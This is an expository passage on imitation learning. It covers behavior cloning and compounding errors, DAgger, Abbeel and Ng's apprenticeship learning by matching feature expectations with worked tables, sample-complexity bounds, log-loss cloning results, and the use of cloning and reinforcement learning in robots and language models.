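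This was a year before Russell's abstract, but the inference was much narrower than the one he proposed. Abbeel and Ng describe the reward as a quadratic penalty for leaving the demonstrated path, so the penalty at 10 centimeters away is four times the penalty at 5. The researchers had chosen that form by hand and took only the path from the demonstration. Such a reward makes sense for a pendulum, but Abbeel and Ng point out that highway traffic is different every time, so retracing an earlier drive would not work.

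### How small errors add up

Pomerleau's missing examples are one case of a general problem. A clone learns from the states the expert visits, but once it is in control, its own actions determine which states it visits. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 steps on the road, and each mistake takes the car off the road. The cost depends on whether the clone has learned how to get back:

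| Length of trip | Expected steps off the road if the car returns after one step | Expected steps off the road if it never returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 steps | 0.4 | 70.5 |

In the last column, doubling the trip nearly quadruples the time off the road, because a longer trip gives the car more chances to leave the road and more time to spend off it.

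*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general limit on how much worse a clone can do than the expert. If the clone errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then over T steps its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In some problems the excess grows with the square of T.

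Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The clone first learns from the expert's recordings. It then acts for itself while the expert says what they would have done in each state it reaches. The program adds these answers to the data, trains a new clone and repeats the process. If an expert who takes over after a wrong action can limit the damage to u, the total damage now grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the error rate on the collected data. For a car that returns to the road quickly, u is small and doesn't depend on the length of the trip. DAgger beat earlier approaches in a car-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

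DAgger reduces compounding errors without inferring a reward, so those errors alone are not a reason to infer one. But DAgger needs an expert who stays available throughout training and can name the right action in situations the expert would never have got into. A planning program can do this easily, as one did for Super Mario Bros., but it is harder for a person watching a car veer toward a ditch.

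### Matching the expert's totals

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng were less concerned with compounding errors than with the difficulty of writing reward functions. They could both drive, but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. The true goal might be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but a computer needs it as a function of things like speed and lane position. People who teach a young adult to drive also demonstrate rather than list how much each of these factors matters. Based on their work with robots and conversations with engineers, Abbeel and Ng believed that this difficulty was a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning more widely.

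Their method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Each feature is between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The value of a policy π is then

w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

The list μ(π) contains the expected discounted total of each feature, and Abbeel and Ng call these totals *feature expectations*. Two policies with the same totals are equally good whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the expert's totals therefore performs as well as the expert, even if it never recovers the expert's weights. If the distance between the two lists of totals is at most ε, the two policies' values differ by at most ε.

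The algorithm looks for such a policy in a loop:

1. Estimate the expert's totals from the recordings. Pick a random policy and calculate its totals.
2. Find the weights that give the expert the largest lead over the best policy found so far. The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1.
3. If that lead is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its totals, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

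Abbeel and Ng's loop is similar to the one in Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories, but the new limit on the weights turns the search in step 2 from a linear program into a quadratic one. A support vector machine solves the same quadratic problem to separate two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also proved that their loop always ends after a limited number of rounds.

Take the recorded driver from the earlier example, whose totals were 6 for progress and 2 for distance from the car in front. The random policy's totals were 3 and 3. The loop then runs like this:

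| Round | Weights for progress and distance | Driver's lead | Policy added, with its totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 and −0.32 | 3.16 | Tailgater: 7 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1 | Cautious driver: 5 and 4 |
| 3 | None gives the driver a lead | 0 | Loop ends |

In the second round, the recorded driver scores 5.2, while the random policy and the tailgater both score 4.2. After the cautious driver joins the collection, for any choice of weights, at least one policy in the collection is as good as the recorded driver.

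The designer can now inspect the policies and pick one, or the program can mix them. If it tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to tailgate or drive cautiously the whole way, its average totals are 6 and 2, the same as the recorded driver's. It therefore earns the same average reward as the recorded driver under every weighting of the two features, even though it never drives the way that driver does.

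This result depends on how well the features express the driver's true reward. If the driver mainly wants never to get dangerously close to another car, a weighted sum of progress and average distance can't express that, and tailgating on half of all trips is far worse than what the driver did. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features express the true reward only approximately, the loss grows in proportion to the error, so a small error does limited harm, but a missing feature can cause a large one.

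### A grid and a highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a 128-by-128 grid. The agent could try to move in any of four directions, but 30 percent of its moves went in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each region a 10 percent chance of having a positive reward. The features recorded which region the agent was in, so the learner had 64 weights to find. The expert followed the best policy for the true reward.

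They compared their method with three ways of copying:

- "Mimic the expert" repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere.
- A stochastic policy used the same action probabilities throughout a region, based on how often the expert took each action there.
- A majority policy always took the expert's most common action in the region.

With reward inference, the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. It needed even fewer when the researchers specified which regions had rewards, but not the amounts. The two regional policies did better than "mimic the expert" at first, because they generalized from one cell to the rest of the region. They never reached the expert's level, because the best action often differs within a region.

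The gap is large, but the methods did not start with the same information. Abbeel and Ng gave their learner an exact solver for the grid, so it did not have to learn the dynamics from the demonstrations. It could calculate what to do in a cell the expert had never visited, while "mimic the expert" had to pick an action at random. The features also matched the regions they had used to create the rewards. The experiment is good evidence that a learner should use a model of its environment, and a rough list of what might matter there, when it has them. A copying method that could generalize between similar cells without using one rule for a whole region would have been a stronger baseline.

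The second experiment used a simulated highway. The car drove at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road on either side. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers chose a policy by inspection. The table compares how the demonstrator and the learned policy spent their time:

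| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator and learner | Time in right lane, demonstrator and learner | Inferred weight for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% and 0.01% | 60% and 60% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% and 13.3% | 47% and 58% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% and 0% | 71% and 74% | −0.106 |
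| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% and 5.7% | 29% and 27% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% and 5.4% | 0% and 0% | 0.009 |

The learner reproduced all five styles recognizably, and the signs of the weights mostly make sense. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so the researchers could not measure how well the learner performed by the demonstrator's own standard. They also chose the final policies themselves, so the result depends partly on their judgment.

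### What 100,000 demonstrations would guarantee

Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations are enough to guarantee good performance. With k features, an allowed loss of ε and a failure probability of δ, it suffices to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

trajectories. For the grid, k is 64 and γ is 0.99. No policy can earn more than 1 point per step, so the highest possible discounted total is 100. Suppose the designer accepts a loss of 10 points and a 5 percent chance of failure. Then ε(1 − γ) is 0.1, the first factor is 128 / 0.01 = 12,800, and the logarithm of 2,560 is about 7.85. Multiplying them gives about 100,450 trajectories.

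Halving the allowed loss to 5 points would quadruple the number of demonstrations needed, and doubling the features to 128 would slightly more than double it. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a much larger grid with the same 64 features would need no more demonstrations, whereas memorizing the expert's action in every cell would take more.

A hundred thousand demonstrations is far more than anyone would record of a person driving, and far more than the experiments needed. The number is so high because the formula has to cover every problem with 64 features, including those where the expert's behavior varies a lot between recordings. The formula also requires the estimated totals for all features to be accurate at once, although errors in features with no weight do no harm. This many demonstrations are therefore enough to keep the loss within 10 points with a probability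 of at least 95 percent, but a given task may need far fewer.

The guarantee covers performance but not recovery of the true reward, as Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment shows. In the middle-lane demonstration, the driver never left that lane, so the recording contains no evidence about whether the left or right lane is worse. The reward weights behind the learned policy were nevertheless −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a machine with those weights would move left, even if the demonstrator would have preferred the right.

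In 1998 Russell defined the problem as finding the reward function that the agent is optimizing. The 2004 method solves only part of that problem, because it uses guesses about the reward to find a policy and can then discard them. It is much better suited to learning skilled behavior from an expert than to finding out what an animal or a person wants.

### When copying is enough

For years, one of the main arguments against plain copying was that a clone's errors might grow with the square of the task's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this problem is often smaller than researchers had thought.

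The result depends on how the clone learns. In the older analysis, the clone learns by minimizing the number of wrong actions. Foster and colleagues instead studied the *log loss*, which is already common in practice. For each expert action, the loss is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the clone gave that action. The loss is 0.69 if the clone gave the action a 50 percent chance and 3.0 if it gave it 5 percent. Minimizing the total loss is the same as choosing the policy that makes the expert's complete recordings most likely.

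The proof is about entire trips rather than single steps. Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, it visits only states that the expert would visit. The change in states that worried earlier researchers happens only after that first disagreement, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whether the clone or the expert is in control. If that chance is 10 percent and the whole trip is worth at most 100 points, the clone loses at most 10 points on average.

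For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

8R × ln(2N / δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded trajectories. The task length, H, doesn't appear directly. If each step is worth up to 1 point, R equals H, so a task twice as long needs twice as many recordings to keep the loss below a fixed number of points. Under the older analysis, it needed four times as many.

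The improvement depends on several conditions:

| Expert | Clone | How the recordings needed grow with H |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the same action in a state | Uses the same parameters at every step | In proportion to H |
| Always takes the same action in a state | Has a separate policy for every step | With the square of H |
| Chooses partly at random | Uses the same parameters at every step | With the square of H in the worst case |

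Nearly all practical cloning systems use the same parameters at every step, so the first condition for a better result usually holds. Foster and colleagues also proved that, in that case, no method can do better in general, even if it can question the expert during training as DAgger does. In line with the theory, the clone's loss did not increase with the length of the task in their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, where rewards were scaled so that longer tasks were not worth more in total.

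This weakens one argument for inferring rewards, but the result assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. A human driver may brake because of something in the mirror or a remark from a passenger. If the clone's input shows only the road ahead, no candidate can reproduce the driver's policy, however many recordings are used. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that cloning probably is unstable in some real applications and that their assumptions may be too coarse to explain why. They also point to earlier theoretical work in which inverse reinforcement learning handles long tasks better, provided the dynamics are known or the learner can practice in the environment. The dynamics were known in Abbeel and Ng's grid.

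The result also applies only to the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. It does not cover changes such as a moved runway or the disabling of two of the simulated ant's legs. The disabled ant crawled forward with an inferred reward but not with a copied policy.

### Improving on the demonstrations

A machine that only copies an expert cannot tell whether a new action is better than the expert's, but one with a reward can try something, score the result and improve. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) applies this idea to robots that learn a reward from videos of tasks such as opening a door. It proposes that a robot could start from a few demonstrations and then use the reward to keep improving through practice. The learned rewards were imperfect. In one test video of pouring, the reward rose correctly as the glass filled but was already high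 when the glass was empty.

Practice is especially valuable when the demonstrations are poor. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (2024) inferred a reward from flawed demonstrations and judgments about which of two demonstrations was better. A policy trained on that reward completed the task 80 percent of the time, compared with almost 90 percent for one trained on the true reward. In one of the tasks, reaching 80 percent took 6,525 comparisons.

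Those comparisons matter because demonstrations alone can also mislead reward inference. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan (2019) observes that inverse reinforcement learning often works poorly in robotics because people find it hard to give robots good demonstrations. Asking people to compare trajectories avoids this problem, but each answer provides very little information. Palan's method, DemPref, makes a rough estimate of the reward from demonstrations, then refines it by asking for comparisons. In simulations, DemPref was significantly more efficient than a standard method that used only comparisons.

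By the time of Abbeel and Ng's paper, researchers working on cloning had moved in a similar direction. *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, by Isaac and Sammut, describes a method that learned a pilot's goals separately from the skill of achieving them, so it could reuse the learned maneuvers on a route that also included new maneuvers. *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*, which Morales and Sammut presented at the same 2004 conference as Abbeel and Ng, describes a method that used recordings of people to find useful actions and added a phase of exploration. Both methods overcame the limits of simple copying without having to explain the pilot's behavior with a complete reward function.

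### Copying in current robots and language models

Recent robots often use a policy that resembles Pomerleau's network more than Abbeel and Ng's planner. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook from October 2026, describes a shift toward end-to-end models that turn sensor readings directly into actions. Prominent examples are vision-language-action models, which generate movements from images and text. Developers can train end-to-end models with demonstrations, rewards or both. The textbook covers both reinforcement learning and imitation learning, and recommends combining hand-designed and learned methods where that helps.

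Language models rely on copying even more directly. Foster and colleagues note that log-loss cloning is the basis of ordinary language modeling. The text so far is the state, the next word is the action, and the people who wrote the text are the demonstrators. Developers use cloning again when they fine-tune a model on examples of good answers.

Developers of language models train them on an enormous number of demonstrations, but the models learn to copy the text rather than infer what reward its writers were maximizing. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, for the same reason that a robot might practice with a reward. The reward usually comes from people's comparisons of answers, as in InstructGPT, or from rules that check the answer, as in DeepSeek's R1.
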